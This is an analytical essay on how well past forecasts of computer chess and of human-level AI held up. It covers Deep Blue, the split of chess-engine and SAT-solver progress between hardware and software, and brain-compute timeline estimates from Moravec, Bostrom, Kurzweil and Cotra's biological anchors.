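Hsu and colleagues' forecast was too early mainly because the machine took longer to build than they expected. Hsu's history of the project, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, shows that work on the new chip did not get fully under way until 1992. The first version was ready in 1995 and the second in 1997. The finished machine was also only a fifth as fast as planned.

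Their estimate of the gain from speed was probably too high as well. Deep Blue was 267 times as fast as Deep Thought, which is 8.1 doublings. At 77 points per doubling, its rating would have been about 3,220, and it should have scored about 5.2 points out of 6 against a player rated 2,900. At 40 points per doubling, its rating would have been about 2,920 and its expected score 3.2. It actually scored 3.5, much closer to the lower prediction, even though it also had better chess knowledge than Deep Thought.

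Other evidence also suggests that each doubling of speed adds fewer rating points at high speeds. Regan notes that on a chart Moravec published in 1998, ratings rise almost in a straight line with search depth up to Deep Thought's immediate successor, but Deep Blue lies well below the line. According to the blog post *the new chess world champion* (2014), the estimated gain fell from about 50 points per doubling to about 30 in the ten years to 2014.

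The calculation that gave 1997 was based on a gain of 77 rating points per doubling of speed and a doubling every 18 months. It was right partly by luck, because the gain per doubling was too high but Deep Blue's speed grew faster than expected. From August 1988, when Deep Thought reached 750,000 positions a second, to May 1997, speed doubled about every 13 months and rose by a factor of 267. Moore's law, at 18 months per doubling, would have given a factor of 57. IBM made up the difference largely by using hundreds of chips.

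### Why later forecasts did better

Forecasters in the late 1980s could extrapolate from past progress. By then programs had risen from beginner to grandmaster level, and several teams had measured how playing strength changed with computer speed. The gap to the world champion had also shrunk from about 2,000 rating points in 1958 to a few hundred.

Programmers had also settled on a method. Early researchers disagreed about whether a program should imitate human strategy or search as many positions as possible, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Nobody could have used a hardware trend to predict when someone would find the right way to imitate a grandmaster. Once search proved more successful in the 1970s, a program's strength depended much more on speed, which was growing steadily. Progress then stayed regular. AI Impacts, a research group, found no jump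 equal to ten or more years of normal progress in the best programs' ratings between 1984 and 2018.

But the later forecasts were more accurate partly because they looked less far ahead. Hsu and colleagues missed by only five years, while Simon and Newell missed by 29. Relative to the predicted wait, their errors were almost the same: the actual wait was 3.5 times as long as Hsu and colleagues predicted and 3.9 times as long as Simon and Newell predicted. Levy's 1986 curve and Kurzweil's forecast were better by both measures. Hsu and colleagues were building the machine and knew more about it than anyone else, but their date was one of the least accurate because it depended on finishing an unusually ambitious project on time.

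### Was Deep Blue the stronger player?

All these scores use the 1997 match as the date when machines overtook the champion, but a six-game match is weak evidence that they had. If half the games end in draws, as they did in this match, each of two equally strong players has a 39% chance of winning over six games. A player rated 50 points lower than the opponent has a 21% chance, and one rated 100 points lower has a 9% chance. Kasparov had also beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, and IBM retired the machine after the second match, which ruled out further games.

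Observers at the time disagreed about how strong Deep Blue was. Levy (1997) placed it among the top four players in the world, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Chabris (1997) called it one of the greatest players of all time. In a mailing-list post, Crocker (1997) argued that it probably would not have survived the preliminary rounds of a world championship, because IBM had tuned it to beat one opponent.

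Regan later estimated the players' strength from the quality of their moves instead of the result. For the 1997 match, he put Deep Blue at 2850 ± 190 and Kasparov at 2585 ± 260. Kasparov may therefore have played well below his usual level. The range for Deep Blue is too wide to show whether it was stronger than Kasparov at his best. The method is also biased, because it measures how closely a player's moves agree with those of a particular chess program.

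AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 2006 as the year chess programs passed the best human players. Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 that year on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above Kasparov's record of 2851. The comparison has a weakness, because programs on that list earn their ratings against other programs, not people. The list also uses ordinary computers, so a more powerful machine could have passed the best humans earlier.

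Matches between humans and machines support a date in the same period. According to Regan, the world champion Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches with programs in 2003. In 2005 the special-purpose machine Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2.

Which forecast was most accurate depends on what counts as beating the champion. If a machine had to win a match, Kurzweil's forecast was almost exactly right, and the forecasts of the 43 people in the 1989 poll were eight years too late on average. If it had to achieve a higher rating than any human had reached, the poll's average was only one year too early, and Kurzweil's forecast was eight years too early.

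## How much of the progress in computer chess came from hardware?

The chess forecasts converted computer speed into rating points, but programmers were also improving their methods during those years. Researchers can separate the two causes by running the same program on different machines to measure the gain from hardware, and different programs on the same machine to measure the gain from software.

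Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered prizes of up to $10,000 for a careful experiment of this kind. He listed three sources of progress, which are better software, bigger computers, and programmers adapting their software to bigger computers. He proposed measuring how little computing power a new program needs to beat an old one running on an old machine, and how much an old program needs to match a new one running on a modern machine. The two results will differ if part of the new program's advantage appears only on fast computers.

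### Why the shares need not add up

A full comparison requires running both old and new programs on both old and new machines. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports all four combinations for SAT solvers, which are programs that try to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The test used three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, on two computers, one from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

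| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine | Gain from the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 | 27 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 | 97 |
| Gain from the new solvers | 41 | 111 | |

Overall, the average rose by 138 problems. The new machine added 27 problems with the old solvers, or 20% of the total gain, and 97 with the new solvers, or 70%. The new solvers added 41 on the old machine. The separate gains of 27 and 41 account for only 68 problems, and solving the other 70 takes both the new machine and the new solvers. Hardware's share of the gain has no single value because nobody can divide those 70 problems between hardware and software.

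Fichte and colleagues concluded that software mattered at least as much as hardware, because new solvers on the old machine did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. The margin is small and depends on the choice of solvers. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and only 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. The winner of a 2019 solver competition solved only 77 on the old machine, perhaps because its programmers had tuned it to modern hardware. The rules also limited the new machine's advantage by restricting each solver to a single core and 512 MB of memory.

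In chess programs too, better software makes faster hardware more useful. With alpha-beta pruning alone, each extra ply takes about six times the work, or 2.6 doublings of speed. Regan describes two later shortcuts. In one, the program searches unpromising moves to a smaller depth. In the other, it tests what happens if the opponent moves twice in a row, and drops the line if its own position is still good. With both shortcuts, each extra ply takes less than twice the work, so ten doublings of speed add at least ten plies instead of four. Ratings rise less than the added depth would suggest, because the shortcuts sometimes make a program miss a good move and each ply adds less strength at greater depth.

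### Estimates from rating lists

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades and that hardware could account for about half of the gain. If hardware speed doubles every two years, its share of about 25 points a year amounts to about 50 points per doubling. She called the estimates of the hardware effect very noisy.

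One of Grace's sources was the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. In 2008 the association moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. Grace estimated from another rating list, the CCRL, that each doubling of cores adds 30 to 60 points and a 64-bit system adds about 30. That leaves at most 30 points for the doubled speed, half of the 60 that people on chess forums usually assumed.

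The highest rating on the Swedish list rose by more than 120 points, because a much stronger program, Rybka 3, arrived at the same time as the new computers. AI Impacts measured the jump as equal to four years of ordinary progress. The Swedish record alone does not show how much of the jump came from the computers, but Grace could tell by comparing it with two other lists, which had not changed their hardware and also showed a large jump for Rybka 3.

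Software also improved when hardware was held fixed. By 2013 the top program on the CCRL was rated 256 points higher than the best program of 2006 running on the same number of processors. That averages about 37 points a year, but nearly all of the gain came in one jump, so the average is a poor guide to the usual rate.

### A modern program on old computers

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. Hippke had Stockfish 8, a leading program with a hand-written formula for judging positions, play about 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs, then matched each speed to the processors of past years. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 million instructions per second. An Intel 486 at 100 MHz, released in 1994, ran at about 70 million, so on this estimate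 a desktop computer could have matched the champion three years before IBM's supercomputer did.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke's second attempt, used measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on old processors, which is a better measure than instructions per second. This moved the date to 1997, still about nine years before desktop programs actually reached that level.

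However, the date of 1997 doesn't seem to follow from Hippke's published figures, in which a rating of 2850 requires about 83,000 positions per move. At three minutes per move, as in a championship game, that is only about 460 positions a second, and Hippke lists 1,000 a second for a 386 processor from 1989. The figures give 1997 only if the computer has about one second per move. But 1989 may be too early, because the ratings come from games between programs and the test did not reproduce the small computer memories of the time. Still, none of these dates is later than Deep Blue's win, so better software could probably have replaced the supercomputer.

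The second test also measured how much each doubling of speed improves play. Hippke halved the number of positions searched per move twelve times. The table averages the results over groups of four halvings.

| Positions per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 |

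The individual measurements are unreliable. At the top of the range, for example, Hippke measured a gain of 14 points from 100 games, far too few to detect such a small difference. But the overall decline in gain per doubling is large and agrees with the shrinking gain per ply that Heinz measured. The point at which the decline sets in varies between programs. The gain fell below 70 points per doubling at about 1 million positions per move for Stockfish 8 and at about 4 million for Houdini 3, a 2013 program.

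Draws are one reason for the decline. The blog post *the new chess world champion* points out that if a program can hold a draw in one game out of five against any opponent, nobody can score more than 90% against it. Under the Elo formula, no opponent can then be rated more than about 380 points above it. For the best programs of 2014, this put the highest possible rating just under 3700. *PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692, although rating lists use different scales. Near such a limit, neither faster hardware nor better software can add many points, even if it greatly improves the program's analysis.

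### An old program on a new computer

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tried the opposite test. Hippke first used Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish. Because a score of zero shows only that the gap is very large, Hippke then chose two programs closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021.

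A good desktop processor of 2021 examined about eight times as many positions per second as one of 2013. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points with eight times as much computing, but it needed 32 times as much to match Stockfish 13.

Hippke compared the 189 points with two estimates of the gap between the versions. The Stockfish team, which tests new versions against old ones, estimated it at 631 points. On the CCRL, where many different programs play each other, it was only 379. Self-play probably inflates the gap, as it may have in the experiments with Belle and Fritz.

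From these figures, Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress. But both gaps appear to have been measured with the versions on equal hardware, so the hardware gain should be added to them. The table recalculates hardware's share with this correction, and also in doublings of computing power.

| Measure | Hardware gain | Software gain | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
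| Doublings of computing power | 3 (eightfold) | 5 (32-fold) | 38% |
| Points, with the CCRL gap | 189 | 379 | 33% |
| Points, with the self-play gap | 189 | 631 | 23% |

The first row is the most reliable because it does not depend on a rating scale. The ratings also don't fit the rest of the test very well. Stockfish 3 gained an average of 63 points per doubling over three doublings. If later doublings added no more than that, five would add at most 315 points, less than either gap.

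Hardware's share may be even lower than 38%, because part of the eightfold speedup came from extra cores, and *The new chess world champion* reports that programs get only about 60 to 65% of the benefit of each doubling of cores. The test also covered only games of 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected the same result in longer games but did not check.

The programs played without opening books (stored lists of good first moves) or endgame tables (lists of the best move in every position with few pieces left). Hippke estimated that the tables add about 50 points and that books and extra memory add little. Christiano wanted to leave such aids out because people had used large computers to produce them. A program that uses them benefits from hardware that the test does not count.

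Measured in computing power, software progress was about as fast as Moore's law. The 32-fold gain from software in eight years is a doubling every 19 months, while the hardware doubled every 32 months. Regan also mentions a 2014 test in which a new program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware 50 times faster. Ten years of software progress were therefore equivalent to more than a 50-fold increase in computing power, or a doubling at least every 21 months.

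### Software that needs large computers

Neural networks have made hardware and software gains harder to separate. In September 2020, Stockfish 12 replaced most of its hand-written evaluation with a small network that runs on ordinary laptops. Stockfish 12 gained roughly 130 points over Stockfish 11, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). *Chessformer* (2026) reports a gain of more than 100 points for Leela, another leading program, from a new network design with about as many parameters as the old one. By comparison, 14 months of work between Stockfish 16 and 17 added about 46 points.

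A test on a fixed machine counts all these gains as software, but producing the software took a lot of computing. Training a network takes far more computing power than running it, and the Stockfish project tests more than 10,000 possible improvements a year on thousands of processor cores. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that recent progress in chess and Go came mainly from hardware that made neural networks practical, because the underlying methods were old. The new network designs show that methods still matter. But nobody could have trained the networks on the computers of the 1990s, so extending Hippke's tests to these networks would require deciding how to count the training.

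More computing doesn't always help unless the method changes too. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that learned by playing against itself until it was barely improving. It was roughly 400 points short of the upper estimate of Stockfish 13's rating, and more of the same training would probably add only tens of points. The paper's proposed changes include a larger network and more search during training, both of which need more computing.

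Measurements of progress in language models have the same problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on the amount of computing and on the older model chosen for comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some of the most important advances did not improve a small model.

### Chess, Go, weather and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, credit hardware with much more of the progress in chess. They collected the ratings and speeds of programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a line to them. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. Variation in computing power "explained" 88% of the variation in ratings.

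| Field | Data points | Improvement with ten times the computing | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | error smaller by 0.30 to 0.36 °F | 73–94% |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | 33 | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

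The last column gives R², which measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, not the share of progress that hardware caused. Chess programs improved steadily over the same decades that computers got faster, so the apparent effect of speed in the fitted line includes those software gains. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra computing power, but it also includes any other improvement that kept pace with hardware.

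Their chess data are consistent with a much smaller hardware share, even though the fitted line accounts for 88% of the variation. Ratings rose 37.6 points a year, and computing power grew 38% a year, or 0.46 doublings. If a doubling alone adds 40 points, roughly what Deep Blue's result suggested, hardware contributed about 19 points a year and software the other 19. This matches Grace's estimate that hardware contributed half.

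The other fields have similar difficulties. Weather forecasters also got satellites and better measurements while their computers improved. The protein result depends on five data points. For BP, the fitted gain is 43 percentage points in drilling success for each tenfold increase in computing power. The company's computing power grew 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020, so this gain alone would have raised the success rate by about 230 points, which is impossible. The model offsets the rise by assuming that drilling with the same computing power became 14 points less successful every year. With two strong trends in opposite directions, a small error in one produces a large error in the other.

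Thompson and colleagues defend their conclusion that computing power caused the improvements by citing experiments within these fields and the large sums that users spent on computers. This is good evidence that computing power helps, and the chess experiments confirm it, but it does not show that hardware was responsible for 88% of the progress in chess.

### How a hardware-only forecast can be right

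A forecaster who ignores software can still predict the right date. Suppose the number of doublings per year is d, each doubling adds h points, and software adds s points a year:

rating gain per year = h × d + s

Dividing the whole gain by the number of doublings gives h + s/d points per doubling. In the chess example that is 37.6 / 0.46, or about 81 points, twice the real effect of hardware. A forecast based on this figure works as long as hardware and software both keep improving at their old rates, because the figure includes the gain from software. The table shows what happens when those rates change.

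| Situation | Hardware-only forecast | Gain with software counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years at the old rates | 376 points | 376 points |
| Ten years with hardware growth halved | 188 points | 283 points |
| A machine ten doublings faster, built at once | 810 points | 400 points |

If hardware progress slows, such a forecast is too pessimistic, because programmers keep improving their methods. It is too optimistic when a wealthy company suddenly builds a much faster machine without the years of software progress that used to accompany such a speedup. Deep Blue was closer to the second case, and it gained less from its speed than its designers had expected in 1990.

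Several published calculations have mixed hardware and software in this way. Grace describes one by Levy and Newborn, who matched each extra ply that faster hardware allowed between 1978 and 1989 with a 200-point rise in the best programs' ratings. Hardware could have caused the whole rise only if software had made almost no progress in those eleven years, which Grace considered implausible. *The new chess world champion* multiplies 50 points per doubling by the nine doublings in 18 years of Moore's law to get 450 points, about the difference between Kasparov and the best programs of 2014. The post says this "checks out", but adds that better algorithms also contributed.

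The same post applied the pace of progress in chess to Go. It measured skill in steps, with a player expected to score 75% against someone one step below. Chess programs had gained about one step every nine years, and the best human Go players seemed to be about 11 steps above Go programs. At that pace, machines would have needed 99 years to catch up. The post warned Go players not to rely on that figure, because some of the progress in chess had come from sudden improvements in software. The post appeared in December 2014. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo used new methods, and Thompson and colleagues roughly estimated that it also had about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

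## How were hardware trends turned into dates for human-level AI?

Forecasters could use chess ratings to measure how far a program was from the world champion, but general intelligence has no such scale. From the 1970s, some forecasters used the human brain as a benchmark instead. They estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then extended the trend in computing prices to find when a computer that fast would become affordable. They also assumed that programmers would have suitable software by then.

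### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, because engineers had already written programs that did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes it as reporting on about a million small patches of the image, ten times a second. Each report says whether the patch contains an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

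1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The second step is much weaker than the first, because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec's paper puts the number of neurons at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neuron count would lower the estimate to 10^12. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he scaled by neuron count in his 1988 book and got 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

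Moravec also cited Deep Blue as support. Its chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about 3% of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with 3% efficiency. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so almost any speed for Deep Blue would have fitted his brain figure. In Hippke's first test, Stockfish matched Kasparov's level with less than a millionth of that figure.

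In 1988 Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he raised the target to 10^14 operations per second (100 million MIPS) and lowered the price to $1,000, but still expected it before 2030 because computing costs had started to fall faster. A personal computer in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so reaching the new target required a millionfold increase in speed, which is 20 doublings, or 30 years at 18 months each.

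### A thousandfold uncertainty

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. The lower bound assumes that programmers can imitate a group of a thousand neurons efficiently, while the upper bound assumes that the computer must simulate every neuron.

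The two bounds differ by a factor of 1,000, or about 2^10, so switching from one to the other moves any predicted date by about ten doubling times. The table starts from a 100-MIPS computer in 1997.

| Doubling time | Year it reaches 10^14 | Year it reaches 10^17 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 | 2027 |
| 18 months | 2027 | 2042 |
| 24 months | 2037 | 2057 |

Bostrom applied the same method to the fastest supercomputer instead of a home computer. In December 1997, the fastest ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He also thought Moore's law had little predictive power after about 2012, so by his own account the method could not support the later dates. In 2005 he added that simulating a whole brain at the level of detail planned by one new neuroscience project would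 take 2 × 10^19 operations per second, 200 times his upper bound.

### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Ray Kurzweil expected the doubling time itself to keep shrinking. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he argues that computers help engineers design better computers. If engineering knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, and computing power in proportion to knowledge, both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the rate of growth rises too. He fitted a curve of this kind to machines of the twentieth century, with S as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

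log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The curve's doubling time is about 14 months in 2000 and less than 11 months in 2025. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 10^16 calculations per second, which $1,000 would buy in about 2023. Like Bostrom, he also gave a second figure, a thousand times higher than the first, for simulating the neurons in detail. His was 10^19.

Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2029, when he expected a computer to converse so well that people could not tell it from a human, and 2045, the date of the "singularity". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the second date from his projection that, by the mid-2040s, the computers built in one year would have a billion times the power of all human brains together. AI Impacts asks why the singularity would require such a large multiple, since on Kurzweil's figures each year's new computers would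 equal all human brains by the early 2030s.

### What the money bought

We can score these forecasts by treating their operations, instructions and calculations as FLOP. This is generous to the forecasters, because AI chips reach their peak speed only on particular kinds of arithmetic. For March 2025, the cost and speed of xAI's Colossus give 2.9 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000 on 16-bit numbers. For 2019, *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, cites an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion FLOP/s, presumably on 32-bit numbers. The supercomputer speeds in the table are for 64-bit numbers.

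| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 computer, 2020 or 2030 | 1.1 × 10^13 for over $10,000 in 2019 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer, before 2030 | 2.9 × 10^13 in 2025 |
| Bostrom, lower bound | 10^14 | Fastest supercomputer, 2004–2008 | 2.6 × 10^14 in 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer, 2015–2024 | 1.1 × 10^18 in 2022 |
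| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $6,000 computer, 2019 | 1.1 × 10^13 for over $10,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 computer, 2023 | 2.9 × 10^13 in 2025 |

Moravec's and Bostrom's hardware forecasts were good. If computing per dollar keeps growing by 30 to 41% a year, $1,000 will buy 10^14 instructions per second, Moravec's estimate for matching the human brain, between late 2028 and late 2029. Adjusting the $1,000 for inflation since 1998 would make the date earlier.

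Kurzweil's hardware forecasts were poor. Computing in 2025 gave about 350 times less for the money than he had expected for 2023, and his curve for 2025 was about 1,700 times too high. Counting 4-bit operations would shrink the gap by only a factor of about four. Even if price-performance improves by 41% a year, $1,000 won't buy 10^16 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers until about 2042. Starting from his curve's value for 2000, price-performance doubled about every 22 months up to 2025, while the curve required a doubling time that started at 14 months and kept shrinking.

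### Did software follow the hardware?

By 2005 the fastest supercomputer was more than twice as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain, but nobody had human-level software to run on it. Moravec had not expected such machines to work on AI. He asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". This was his largest mistake about money. Companies now spend billions of dollars on computers for AI, and they can do so because they train a model once and then run many copies. Moravec had foreseen this, writing that large computers would do the learning and smaller ones in robots would use the results.

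Moravec also argued that AI had progressed slowly because researchers' budgets shrank about as fast as computers got cheaper from 1960 to 1990, so AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS. His adviser John McCarthy instead believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed new theories. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), a published exchange, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer mattered. He pointed out that if it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Large AI companies have since concentrated computing power among a few researchers in roughly this way.

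Bostrom and Kurzweil both expected the software to come from studying the brain. Bostrom made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about its basic principles by 2012. His main evidence was that the cortex is adaptable. For instance, after surgeons redirected visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area learned to process vision. He inferred that programmers would need to copy only a few learning rules, not a different design for each ability. Kurzweil argued that the resolution of brain scanners doubled every year, but AI Impacts notes that he never converted this into a date for finished software.

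Developers train today's AI models with a different method, backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each connection in an artificial neural network to reduce the network's errors. Bostrom mentioned it in 1998 but thought it did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. He was right that a simple learning method could achieve a lot with enough hardware, but he picked the wrong method. By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

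### Cotra's biological anchors

All these forecasts compared the speed of a computer with that of a brain, without estimating the computation needed for training. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report estimating when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

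Cotra first estimated how much computation such training would take with the methods of 2020, using six hypotheses that she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises them.

- The lifetime anchor uses the computation in a human brain from birth to age 32.
- The evolution anchor uses the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons.
- Three neural network anchors assume a model that does as much computing as a brain for the same amount of experience, and estimate how much data it needs to learn from.
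- The genome anchor is similar but gives the model only as many adjustable numbers as there are bytes in the human genome.

The three neural network anchors differ in their "horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. A model learning to predict the next word gets this feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company may need months. Cotra's short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium one from there to about 12 days, and the long one from there to about 32 years.

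She then assumed three trends. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years or so, until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would grow quickly until 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's yearly output. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. After 2025 these rates multiply to

1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5-fold a year

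The product is the growth in effective computation, which counts efficiency gains as extra hardware. The next table gives each anchor's median and weight. Its last two columns come from a simplified calculation that starts from the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and ignores the limits on prices and spending. One column uses 2.5-fold growth, and the other uses 10.7-fold growth, an estimate of the growth that actually occurred.

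| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Affordable at 2.5-fold | Affordable at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2033 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2045 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2049 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2065 | 2037 |

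Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were much too low.

The weights turn these figures into probabilities. If a developer can afford 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2049, that exceeds the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which have a combined weight of 30%. It also equals the median of the medium-horizon anchor, which adds half of that anchor's 30% weight. The chance that training is affordable by then is therefore roughly 45%. Cotra's full model, which uses a spread around each median, gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) restates the result as about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

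### How the assumptions turned out

The blogger Scott Alexander graded the report six years later. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox on a successor to Cotra's model, which used Epoch AI's data. It found that effective computation had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and the successor model had expected 3.6-fold. (The 3.6 probably includes the fast growth that Cotra expected before 2025, since her later rates give only 2.5.)

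| Factor | Cotra's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.3-fold a year | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |
| Spending | Fast growth to 2025, then 1.4-fold a year | 1.9-fold a year for the leading clusters, 2019–2025 |
| Length of training runs | Left out | 1.5-fold a year since 2018 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year | About 3-fold, by Epoch AI's estimate |

Cotra's hardware assumption was very good. Algorithms accounted for most of the error, about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a study of image classifiers in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that because researchers could work directly on a fixed image test, but nobody could yet test a transformative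 model.

A faster estimate available at the time, a halving every 16 months, equals a 1.7-fold improvement a year, still far below 3-fold. Alexander attributes the gap to a tenfold variation in measured progress between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones.

The estimate that algorithms improve 3-fold a year is also uncertain, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the measured rate depends on the scale of computing. If some new methods help only at large scale, their gains are partly due to hardware, as with the SAT solvers. If actual computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Crox's data, developers could reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2031 with algorithmic progress of 3-fold a year, in 2035 with 1.7-fold, and in 2037 with 1.3-fold.

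The same uncertainty affects whether the lifetime anchor has already failed. If efficiency tripled every year for five years, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be worth about 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, ten times the anchor's median. If efficiency grew 1.3-fold a year, it would be worth only 2 × 10^27 FLOP, below the median.

Crox's recalculation of the successor model gave 2030 instead of a date in the 2040s. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 post that appears to be his report card, attributes the change to faster growth and to evidence that AI could already automate 1 to 10% of AI research tasks, which lowered the estimate of the computation required. The post also describes growth as five times faster than the model had assumed. But the date depends on orders of magnitude per year, and by that measure 10.7-fold growth is less than twice as fast as 3.6-fold growth.

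Some readers identified the weak inputs early. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out in 2022 that most of the work had gone into the training estimate, which spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, and little into the trends in price, spending and algorithms. According to Alexander, Marius Hobbhahn, who also forecast the limits of GPUs, wrote that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates instead of ranges, and he expected faster algorithmic progress.

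Outside forecasters' estimates would have made the model's dates later. In a forecasting tournament called the XPT, superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, estimated future computing prices and spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* found that putting their estimates into the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster put the chance at 3.75%, so they evidently did not believe that being able to afford the computation would be enough to produce transformative AI.

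### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that biological estimates are almost no help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. By Alexander's account, he expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. The computation a task needs depends on the program's method, and a brain uses computation differently from a machine. Yudkowsky also thought that if known methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would have thirty years to find better ones. He therefore expected human-level AI before Cotra's median date, either because existing methods worked sooner than she expected or because someone replaced them.

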